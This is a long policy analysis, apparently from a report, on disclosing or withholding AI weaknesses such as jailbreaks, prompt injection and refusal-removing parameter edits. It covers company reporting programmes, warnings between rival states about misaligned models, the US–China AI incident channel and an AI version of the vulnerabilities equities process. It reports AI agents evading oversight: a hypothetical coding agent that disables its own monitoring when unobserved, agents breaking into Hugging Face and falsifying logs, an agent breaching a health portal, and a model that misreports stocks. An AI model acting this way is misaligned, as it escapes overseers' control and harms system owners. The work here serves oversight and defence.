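People without a government agreement have a much harder time reporting a weakness. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies, from model developers to makers of chatbot applications. They found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Model developers did better, with 8% lacking a reporting channel and 48% mentioning AI risks.

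The companies that did mention AI disagreed about which weaknesses to accept. Policies that addressed the subject treated these kinds of report as follows:

| Weakness | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
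| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Google's policy excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason holds when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when a user gets help with a weapon, because the harm then falls on other people. The second is realistic, though the work with AISI suggests that developers can still make jailbreaks harder to find.

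These counts are small, and an exclusion doesn't always mean a company ignores the problem. Piao and colleagues note that some companies have separate channels for AI reports, including Google's programme for abuse risks. Their data end in August 2025, and policies were changing quickly.

To use a company's separate channel for jailbreaks, researchers typically have to apply to a programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission before telling anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who is turned away, or refuses to sign, has no safe way to report a jailbreak that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. Publishing it would help those people before the developer could respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to contact acquaintances inside companies to get attention for their own findings. AISI, by contrast, met OpenAI's engineers about once a week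 to discuss the same kind of weakness.

Researchers have proposed ways to make reporting less dependent on personal contacts. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee adapt the software disclosure procedure to a wider class of problems. Developers would document what a model is for, and a departure from that description could count as a flaw even if no attacker was involved. For example, if a medical chatbot's documentation promised reliable answers in Spanish, a researcher could report that it gave wrong doses in that language. An independent panel would settle disputes over what counts as a flaw, which would make it harder for a company to reject a report by calling the behaviour normal. Seven companies in the vendor study gave that reason for excluding some AI reports.

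*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, calls for standard report forms, broad reporting programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a system for passing each report to everyone it affects. The vendor study suggests that legal protection has advanced furthest, at least in written policies. About two-thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules, compared with 18% of those that did not mention AI.

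In Britain, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre have advised developers on public programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists their recommendations, which include a clear scope, reports that are easy to reproduce, and fixing known weaknesses before launch. The two bodies warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

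### From one developer to another

Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so reporting one to a single developer may protect only some of the people at risk. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers tell one another about significant risks and the measures that reduce them. Anthropic was testing the idea with other laboratories. Britain's voluntary code for AI security makes a similar recommendation. According to HackerOne's *Cyber Security of AI*, a developer that can't provide an update should have a way to warn customers and other developers.

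In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. Anthropic also planned to give the Forum its method for building the nuclear filter, which competitors could then use. Sharing a defence is easier than sharing an attack. A developer that shares a jailbreak has to admit that its model failed, and the recipient could use the jailbreak to embarrass a competitor or let it be stolen through poor security.

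Government testers could avoid some of these problems by trying each new attack on every model they have access to and warning all the affected developers. They would need terms that let them use one company's confidential information to protect another. Even then, the warning might reach only companies with an agreement. The Forum's members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so there was no agreed way to tell DeepSeek about a jailbreak that also worked on its models.

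## Whether a state would reveal misalignment in a rival's model

A jailbreak does nothing until somebody uses it, so an agency that keeps one secret at least controls its own use of it. Misalignment, a model's pursuit of unintended aims, can cause harm without an attacker. Suppose American testers discover that a Chinese coding agent switches off its own monitoring whenever it detects no sign of a test. If they say nothing, the agent will keep doing this in Chinese companies, in any American companies that have adopted it, and perhaps on computers whose owners have never heard of it. The testers may be right to judge the behaviour NOBUS because no other government knows about it, but it is dangerous even if nobody else ever finds out.

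A state can still gain by staying silent if the flaw harms only the model's owner. Suppose a Chinese logistics model overstates the army's stocks of ammunition because its training rewarded reports of full depots. The army would be weaker in a war, so American planners might choose not to reveal the fault. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that loses control of a very advanced AI endangers every other state too. Some of its scenarios are speculative, such as an AI that hacks robots and uses them to spread bioweapons, but AI agents have already broken into computers abroad. The two kinds of case may also be hard to tell apart, because the flaw that led a model to deceive its own army might also lead its successor to deceive everyone.

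### What a state could find out

Open-weight models are the easiest to examine. Testers can download one and study its internal activity without the developer's knowledge. They can also put it through thousands of staged situations, including some in which nobody seems to be watching. But a Chinese ministry may run a retrained version with other instructions and tools, and findings about the original's internal activity may not apply to that version.

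Outsiders can test a closed model only through the developer's service. Better evidence would come from inside the company, such as test results or worried messages between engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state needs only a zero-day in Slack or the iPhone to spy on AI projects at most companies. An agency that learned of misalignment this way would have relied on a software flaw it had kept secret, and a detailed warning could lead to that flaw being discovered and fixed.

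A state may also find traces of an agent that has escaped its owner's control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions two cases involving OpenAI's models. In the first, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Traces like these are better evidence that a breach happened than of why. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but a victim may not be able to tell which it has suffered. Australia was dealing with a company from an allied country, but if the agent had been Chinese, its officials would have had to consider whether somebody had sent it.

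| Evidence | Main doubt | What a detailed warning might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a downloaded model | The rival may run a different version | Testing methods |
| Tests through the developer's service | Hidden instructions may explain the behaviour | The testers' accounts |
| Intercepted messages or stolen parameters | The rival may already know | A spy or a zero-day |
| Traces on outside computers | Somebody may have ordered the attack | How the victim monitors its network |

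### When telling pays

A private warning gives the rival a chance to fix the model without public embarrassment. A warning to allies lets them stop using the model even if the rival does nothing, though each extra recipient might leak the source. Publication reaches everyone who has downloaded the model, but a publicly accused government may feel obliged to deny the problem. Silence protects the source and leaves the other options open. The state that found the behaviour could also exploit it, for instance by learning what triggers it and triggering it in a crisis. But that state would be relying on a model that its own developer can't control, and the damage might spread beyond the rival's borders.

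To choose between a private warning to the rival and silence, a government could make five estimates:

- q, the chance that the rival believes the warning and acts on it
- p, the chance that the misalignment would otherwise harm the finder
- D, the size of that harm
- A, the advantage the finder loses by telling
- C, the cost of exposing its source

Telling pays when

q × p × D > A + C.

With invented values of q = 0.3, p = 0.1 and D = 100, the left side is 3. The government should therefore warn its rival only if the combined loss from giving up the advantage and exposing the source is less than 3. If each loss is 1, it should send the warning, because the left side exceeds the combined loss by 1.

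Distrust lowers q, because the rival must believe the warning before acting on it. A q of 0.3 might combine a 50% chance that the rival believes the warning with a 60% chance that it then acts. If relations worsen and the chance of belief falls to 15%, q falls to 0.09 and the left side to 0.9. Warning the rival is then no longer worthwhile, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

Proof can make the rival more likely to believe the warning, but how much the finder loses by sending it depends on where the proof came from. Suppose proof raises the chance of belief to 90%, which makes q 0.54 and the left side 5.4. If the model is open-weight, the finder can send a test for the rival to run on its own copy, so C stays at 1 and the margin grows to 3.4. If the proof consists of intercepted messages, sending it might raise C to 4 and shrink the margin to 0.4. In that case, an agency with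 a spy inside the company would do better to send a vague warning, even though a suspicious government can easily ignore it.

The rule slightly understates the case for telling, because the finder loses A only if the rival acts. Its results also depend heavily on D. If the damage from a loss of control were 10,000 instead of 100, even a warning with a 1% chance of success would be worth 10. But a figure that large could justify almost anything, including an attack on the rival's laboratory. The rule also leaves out harm to third countries. A government that bans the model from its own networks may reduce p, which would also reduce any selfish reason to warn others.

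### Warnings to Iran and Russia

ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, a July 2015 directive, already requires American intelligence agencies to warn people, including foreigners, about some dangers. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting the victim. A senior officer can waive the duty, for example if a warning would unduly endanger sources, methods or defence operations, or if the victim is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict. A different officer should confirm that the threat is credible. Agencies can remove details that would identify a source and, if nothing else would protect the source, deliver the warning anonymously.

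The directive's example grounds for a waiver let an agency weigh C, but none lets it stay silent merely because an attack would weaken a rival. But misalignment would seldom qualify for a warning, because a tendency that testers notice in a model is usually not a specific or impending threat, and the directive defines intentional killing as the deliberate killing of particular people. An agent that was already tampering with a hospital's equipment would come closer to qualifying, though officials would have to decide whether software can intend to kill.

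In January 2024 the United States privately warned Iran that ISIS-K, the Islamic State's affiliate in Afghanistan, was preparing an attack. Two suicide bombings then killed at least 95 people in Kerman, at a ceremony for an Iranian general whom an American drone had killed in 2020. The two countries have no diplomatic relations (The Independent, *US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack*). American officials told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the intelligence was specific enough that it might have helped Iran stop the bombers, though Iran may have judged it differently.

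On 6 March 2024 the United States told Russia that the Islamic State might attack Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow. Such specific warnings to an adversary are reportedly rare, because they can reveal how the United States got the information. Russia seems to have taken this one seriously at first. On 7 March its security service announced that it had stopped an attack on a synagogue, which the warning had also mentioned, and a cloakroom worker later recalled stricter checks at the hall. But on 19 March President Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as "outright blackmail", and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall.

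The U.S. warning to Moscow named the right place but suggested that the attack would come within days, according to MCAC's *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*. Some American officials speculated that the Russians relaxed when those days passed without an attack. This would be a bigger problem with misalignment, because a model might behave well for months after a warning, and the state that found the misalignment could seldom say when the model would start to misbehave.

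The warning also led some people to suspect the United States, which had sent it. Putin tried to blame Ukraine for the attack, and PolitiFact described social media posts that cited the warning and suggested that the United States was involved. If a model did serious harm after a foreign government had warned about it, its owner might likewise suspect that government of sabotage.

Russia had responded differently in December 2017, when Putin called President Trump to thank him for a CIA tip about planned bombings in St Petersburg. MPR News' *Kremlin says Putin thanked Trump for CIA tip on bombings* (2017) reports that Russia detained the suspects and promised to pass on anything it learned about threats to the United States. Putin thanked the Americans for another tip in 2019. So q can be high even between rivals, and the rule leaves out the benefit of a possible warning in return.

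These cases are better evidence about q and C than about A. The United States had little to gain from Islamic State attacks on Russia or Iran, so it gave up little by warning them, and the Moscow warning was also meant to protect Americans there. Telling China about a misaligned model, by contrast, would help a competitor make a better product, and perhaps a better weapon.

### Giving safety technology to a rival

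The United States has sometimes helped a rival make its weapons safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both sides clearly benefited from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. But the United States was sharing its own device. If it had claimed to have found a fault in a Soviet bomb, Soviet officials would have been less willing to accept the claim and would have asked how the Americans knew.

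Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating with a rival on AI safety. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. A warning about misalignment could involve all four. Safety work sometimes makes models more useful, so a repair might strengthen the rival's model, and the improvement might spread to other developers. The warning might also expose secret methods the finder used. And the rival might suspect that a suggested repair contains a backdoor, with some reason to after Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator the NSA supplied.

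They conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI than on evaluations or infrastructure. A warning about a particular model is the result of an evaluation, so sharing one is among the harder kinds of cooperation. The state that found the fault might make the warning easier to accept by sending a general test for the behaviour without saying whose model prompted it. The rival could then find and repair the fault itself without admitting anything. The sender would still have to be careful, because some techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities in a test also help its developer improve it.

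### Sabotage instead of a warning

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will respond to a rival's most advanced AI projects with threats, because a project's owner may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the AI and endangers everyone if it loses control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It is modelled on nuclear deterrence, and each side expects the other to sabotage any attempt at dominance. Their ladder of escalation runs from espionage to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres, physical attacks on them and finally wider hostilities.

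On this view, evidence that a rival's unfinished model is misaligned may be a reason to sabotage it. Unlike a warning, sabotage works even if the rival doesn't believe there is a problem, or believes it and carries on regardless. Hendrycks and colleagues think officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI. More proof would not change these officials' minds, because they already believe the danger is real.

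Sabotage, though, can't remove a model that people have already downloaded, and it invites retaliation. Tampering with a training run might even make the model less predictable. The possibility of sabotage also makes warnings less credible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough that a cyberattack on one could go unnoticed. A Chinese laboratory that received an American warning would have to consider whether the Americans had caused the fault, or invented it to slow the project down.

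Such a standoff would also make exposing a source more damaging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only while states can monitor one another's projects, which may not always be possible. A detailed warning might reveal how the sender had been watching the rival. If the rival then cut off that access, the sender could miss the next fault and would find sabotage harder. Agreed inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues favour as a supplement to spying, would avoid most of this damage because the rival would already know how the inspectors had found the problem.

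### The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed this the next day in almost the same words, but wrote "AI incidents" instead of "SI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also established a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

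On 10 November, ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

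As EconoTimes describes the channel, each side would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A fault that American testers found in a Chinese coding agent would not fit that description, because the model isn't American and there may not have been an incident yet. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told VOA that the governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Officials could still use the channel for other warnings, but nothing announced so far obliges them to.

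Even alerts about a country's own models depend on companies reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for an alert would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese health database, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia, the US government might be unable to alert China until the company reported it. Under the American practices published in October, reporting such behaviour is voluntary.

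Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. But even a modest channel could raise q if officials used it often. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing make a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who had exchanged accurate reports about minor incidents would have some basis for judging a more alarming report.

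Bucknall and colleagues suggested in 2025 that countries could agree on a common definition of an AI incident and on what information to share and with whom. If the definition covered dangerous behaviour that testers find before it causes harm, the Americans could report the Chinese coding agent through the channel as a matter of routine. If it covered only actual harm, they would have to make a special decision to warn China, and the agency whose source was at risk could argue against it.

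## Applying the equities process to AI weaknesses in peace and in war

The VEP charter would probably not require American testers to submit a dangerous AI model weakness for review, because its wording, read literally, lets an agency keep most AI model weaknesses without asking the board. The White House published the charter in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and officials may have agreed in private on how it applies to AI.

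### The charter's wording

The U.S. Government charter's definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness in an information system that "could be exploited", which is broad enough to include a jailbreak or a pattern that makes a drone miss a tank. The charter's exemption for "publicly known" flaws, meaning those that the maker is aware of or that are in print, is harder to apply. Every large developer knows that people can jailbreak its models, and researchers have published most of the common methods. No jailbreak needs review if the flaw is the model's general susceptibility, but nearly every new one does if each text counts as a separate flaw, because the developer has rarely seen the exact wording.

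The charter lets the agency that finds a flaw judge whether it meets the threshold, so the agency can pick the interpretation that suits it. It can justify a review by pointing out that "new zero-day vulnerability information" also counts as newly discovered, or avoid one by saying that the developer has known about jailbreaks for years.

A company can also be "aware" of a jailbreak that hardly anyone else knows about. If an agency independently found a jailbreak that a researcher had already reported to the developer under a non-disclosure agreement, the charter would treat it as publicly known. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An agency could argue that xAI has been aware of that jailbreak since then.

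Two of the charter's other exclusions could also cover some AI weaknesses. One is for the "misuse of available device features". Following instructions is a feature of a language model, so an agency could describe prompt injection as a misuse of it. The other is for devices with no security features by design, which would describe an open-weight model that its developer never trained to refuse anything. Jailbreaks fit these exclusions less well, because a trained refusal is a security feature and a jailbreak gets around it much as the overlong user name gets around the router's password check.

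Annex B, the board's list of questions, assumes that a flaw is in a commercial product from a private company. A targeting model that the Chinese army trained for itself has no such supplier. The charter's scope "includes" commercial and government-built software, but the charter defines government-built software as software for the US government's own use, so an agency could plausibly treat a foreign army's model as outside the process.

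Even when a model has a supplier, it may be the wrong party to tell about a weakness. Chinese rules might require a Chinese developer to pass an American report to the industry ministry within 48 hours, although it is unclear whether regulators would count a jailbreak as a flaw in a network product. Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

### Three cases in peacetime

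If the board reviewed AI weaknesses anyway, it could apply the rule for software flaws, which was to disclose if (r + l) × H × f > U. Here r is the yearly chance that an adversary will rediscover the weakness, l is the yearly chance that someone will steal it, H is the harm to one's own side, f is the share of that harm a fix would prevent, and U is the value of using the weakness for a year. The three cases below and their values are invented, with H and U in millions of dollars.

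In the first case, the NSA finds a short text that makes both a leading American chatbot and a Chinese open-weight model ignore their restrictions. The agency could use it to get confidential documents out of a Chinese company's customer assistant, and criminals could use it to get help with hacking. Most of Annex B's defensive questions favour disclosure, because hundreds of millions of people use the products and an attacker needs only a chat window. Attackers would also want such a text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

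With r at 0.5, l at 0.02 and H at 100, the expected harm is 52 a year. A fix would prevent perhaps 30% of that, or 15.6 a year, since attackers have other jailbreaks and nobody can update the downloaded Chinese copies. The agency has other ways to get the documents, so U is only 4. That is less than the avoidable harm, so the agency should disclose.

In the second case, the agency learns that a certain arrangement of lights on a ship's deck makes the Chinese navy's image recognition miss the ship. Annex B's defensive questions hardly apply, because no American uses the product and a patch would help only the Chinese navy. H is not quite zero, since an American drone trained on similar pictures might have the same blind spot. The agency can't use the trick in peacetime without revealing it, so U is only the value of holding it in reserve. The avoidable harm is 0.3 and U is 1, so the comparison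 favours retaining the weakness.

In the third case, an interpretability finding, agency researchers discover that altering a small set of parameters stops a popular open-weight model from refusing any request. Ministries, banks and hospitals around the world run copies of the model. An intruder on a ministry's server could make the change, and the assistant would then give any employee whatever they ask for. One of Annex B's questions is whether exploiting the flaw is enough by itself to cause harm. Here it mostly isn't, because the intruder has to break into the server first, and a criminal with a private copy can already remove its refusals in other ways.

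Any university laboratory could make the same discovery, so r is 0.7. No patch exists, but operators could check whether someone had altered their copy, so f is only 0.05. The avoidable harm is 1.8. U is 1 because an intruder on the server can usually read the documents directly. The result narrowly favors disclosure, but it would reverse if f fell below about 0.03.

### The same cases in war

Now suppose the United States and China are at war. Enemy hackers do more damage than criminals, so H doubles in every case. U rises fivefold for the jailbreak, tenfold for the interpretability finding and a hundredfold for the lights, which could now hide a troop ship.

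| Case | r + l | H | f | Avoidable harm | U | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared jailbreak, peace | 0.52 | 100 | 0.3 | 15.6 | 4 | Disclose |
| Shared jailbreak, war | 0.52 | 200 | 0.3 | 31.2 | 20 | Disclose |
| Blinding lights, peace | 0.12 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | Retain |
| Blinding lights, war | 0.12 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | Retain |
| Refusal finding, peace | 0.72 | 50 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 1 | Disclose |
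| Refusal finding, war | 0.72 | 100 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 10 | Retain |

Only the decision on the refusal finding changes. The decision on the jailbreak would change too if officials raised U for the war and left H at its peacetime value, because 15.6 is less than 20. This mistake would be easy to make because a hacking unit can show the board what a jailbreak has produced, but nobody can show it the enemy attack that a fix would have prevented.

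The board could also tell only the American developers about the jailbreak. Suppose this prevents 20% of the harm instead of 30%, and the agency loses a quarter of the jailbreak's value because the secret might spread. In peacetime, full disclosure is still better, with a net gain of 11.6 (15.6 − 4) compared with 9.4 (10.4 − 1). In wartime, telling only the Americans is better, with a net gain of 15.8 (20.8 − 5) compared with 11.2 (31.2 − 20). Partial disclosure is more practical for a hosted model than for software. A software patch reaches enemies along with everyone else, but a chatbot developer can add a filter on its own servers, and outsiders see only that some requests now fail.

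The rule doesn't count the refusal finding's value to research. American developers might use the finding to build a monitor that detects tampering in their next models. If that use were worth more than 6.4 a year, the difference between 10 and 3.6, the agency should tell them about the finding even during the war.

The lights are valuable only if they still work when war begins. If they had a 70% chance of surviving each six-monthly retraining, as in the earlier drone example, they would have only about an even chance of working in a war that began a year after the discovery. U would fall from 100 to 49, which is still far more than the avoidable harm. The agency should nevertheless warn the operators of American drones that might have the same blind spot.

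### Arguments for and against hoarding in wartime

The charter's public text lists military operations among the interests the board serves but has no separate rules for wartime. The arguments here are therefore inferences from the charter's peacetime criteria and from the evidence on AI weaknesses.

The main argument for keeping a weakness secret is that doing so could save lives. Annex B already includes a question about protecting troops, and few officials would vote to disclose a flaw that might help a troop ship cross a strait. Disclosure is ordinarily justified because the repair makes customers safer, but when the only customer is the enemy's navy, the repair helps the enemy. Warning an American developer is also risky, because the knowledge may have come from a captured drone or a spy inside an enemy laboratory, and most of a company's engineers have no security clearance. A board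 that meets monthly is also of little use to a commander who must decide the same night.

These arguments assume that only the enemy's systems have the weakness, which is often untrue of commercial models. American companies use Chinese models too, and their copies would keep running if war broke out. Allied armies and hospitals may run the same models, and H as defined excludes harm to them. Even a purely military trick can endanger civilians, because a targeting model that fails to detect a warship might target the ferry behind it.

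Others may also discover a stockpiled weakness. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security researcher, Himanshu Anand, who reported a serious flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. This is one anecdote about software, so it can't be used to estimate how often people independently find the same AI weakness. But people can also use AI tools to search for jailbreaks, and a war would give thousands of them a reason to do so.

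The danger of theft is a much better argument against hoarding shared weaknesses than against hoarding weaknesses in the enemy's own systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. If Chinese spies stole the file on the ship's lights, their navy would retrain its model and the Americans would lose an advantage. But if they stole the shared jailbreak, they could use it against American companies, as happened with EternalBlue.

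Secrecy also deprives American developers of knowledge they need to protect the armed forces. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security calls for contracts under which no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval, according to a passage quoted by Fudan University. An agency that hides a shared weakness from the supplier may leave an adversary a way to do this. The clause also covers anyone who would "materially modify" a system, so a developer that found the weakness itself might need approval from officials who don't know how urgent the repair is before it could fix the military's copy.

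On balance, whether American or allied systems share the weakness matters more than whether there is a war. An agency can check much of this in an afternoon by trying the attack on models in use at home and among allies. If the attack fails on all of them, keeping the weakness secret in wartime is easy to defend. But this doesn't prove that all American and allied systems are safe, because users adapt their copies of the models and some of those copies may be vulnerable.

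### Existing proposals

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is the closest published proposal to an AI equities process. It grew out of a dispute over a jailbreak, and recounts that researchers at Amazon and other companies reportedly got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June. Anthropic called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had seen only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took the model offline. The two sides had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was.

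CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each one, try it on other developers' models, rate its severity and decide how to disclose it safely. The proposal does not address whether an agency may withhold a jailbreak it has found itself.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give a similar job to an independent clearinghouse. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then keep the report secret for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. This would protect users better than a report to one company. But if the NSA were among the government bodies, its hackers could learn of each jailbreak before anyone had blocked it. Critics make the same objection to China's reporting rule. The clearinghouse would need a rule against using its reports for hacking.

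Some disclosure channels already exist. *FLARE-AI* (2026), by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities, presents a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. Gold Eagle discloses software flaws through a platform run by the same university, according to Mondaq. A board that decided to reveal an AI weakness could use either route.

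### What an AI version would need

These proposals deal mainly with intake and disclosure. An equities process would also need rules for retaining a weakness. Most of the retention rules suggested here are inferences from the VEP's record and the three cases.

| Part | Suggested rule | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Submit new methods that reliably unlock serious harm, even if the developer knows of similar ones | Inference, using a severity scale from CNAS |
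| Board | Add the health department, and cleared outside specialists without a vote | Inference |
| Record keeper | A body with no hacking operations | Adapted from Schwartz and Knake's 2016 proposal for the VEP |
| Review | Every three months, and after each new version of the model | Inference |
| No patch | Tell users how to reduce the risk | Lohn and Hoffman |
| Wartime | Short exemptions that expire | Inference |
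| Misalignment | A separate track with a presumption in favour of telling | Inference |
| Public counts | Yearly totals by type, including weaknesses retained | Adapted from Schwartz and Knake, and from Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

The threshold needs a definition of vulnerability that doesn't depend on whether an attacker misused a feature. Musser and colleagues use CERT/CC's definition, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak fits this definition because it breaks the developer's policy, even when it relies on an ordinary ability such as writing fiction. Thousands of trivial tricks also fit, so the board would need a way to exclude them.

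CNAS's scale could do most of this. It rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in a single exchange or throughout an agent's long task, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. An equities board would have to reverse the last measure, because CNAS treats a jailbreak as more serious if it has spread widely, but one that is already on social media can't be kept secret. The board should spend its time on methods that score high on the first three measures and that few people know.

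Even so, the board could face a heavy workload. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases. If 200,000 AI weaknesses arrived each year and only one in a thousand reached the board, it would have to consider about 17 at each monthly meeting. The board could reduce its workload by refusing to consider a weakness until the agency had measured how often attempts to exploit it succeed, and on which models. Jay Gazlay, the official in MeriTalk's report, similarly wants proof that attackers can exploit a software flaw before he tells anyone to fix it.

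The health department has no permanent seat on the current board, although many of these weaknesses would harm hospitals. It can ask to join a case only if it knows the case exists. Outside specialists, preferably not employees of AI companies, could judge whether a university laboratory would soon find the same weakness.

Finding a record keeper is harder. CNAS wants the NSA to help run its process, presumably for its skill, but the NSA would be keeping records of decisions in which it has a stake. CAISI is the natural alternative because it runs no hacking operations, but in late 2026 it had a small budget and no permanent leader. Whichever body keeps the records should store them separately from the working attacks, so that someone who stole the records would learn which models were weak but not how to exploit them.

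The VEP's yearly reassessment is too slow for most AI weaknesses. If the chance that someone else finds a weakness is 50% a year, the agency has an 84% chance of still being the only one that knows about it after three months (0.5^0.25), but only a 50% chance after a year. A new version of the model may also have removed the weakness, and the agency then loses nothing by disclosing it.

The board could still help users when no patch exists. Lohn and Hoffman point out that finders often keep quiet about flaws that nobody can patch, and that advice on reducing the risk would give finders a reason to report them. For example, companies that host open-weight models for customers could add a filter, even if the developer was in a hostile country and never replied. Advice that reaches thousands of users will also reach the enemy, so the board should treat issuing it as publication.

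In wartime, a commander could keep a weakness secret without a board vote for, say, 30 days, if specialists had first tested it on American and allied systems. The board would then have to renew or end the exemption, and all exemptions would lapse within a fixed time after the fighting stopped. Without an end date, the weaknesses would probably stay secret because nobody would have to justify it.

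Misalignment needs its own track because the cost rule assumes that a weakness does no harm until somebody hostile finds it. The test for whether to tell a rival fits better. It weighs the likely benefit of a warning against the lost advantage and the exposed source. Sorting cases will be difficult. CNAS (2026), in a separate paper on alignment, observes that a model compromised by an adversary may behave much like a misaligned one. Officials should therefore start on the misalignment track whenever the cause is unclear and the model could harm people outside the rival's own forces. If the cause turned out to be an American backdoor, the case would need a different discussion.

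Public counts would show whether any of this was happening. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* quotes Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the institute, on the government's unpublished testing framework. If companies built harmful capabilities and governments used them, she said, "we wouldn't know". Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. An equities process could add the number of weaknesses agencies had submitted, disclosed and retained. In wartime even a total might help an enemy, for instance if the count for military image recognition rose from zero to one. The government could therefore delay the figures for some types by a few years. Congress could make the counts compulsory by extending the law that already requires yearly totals for software flaws.
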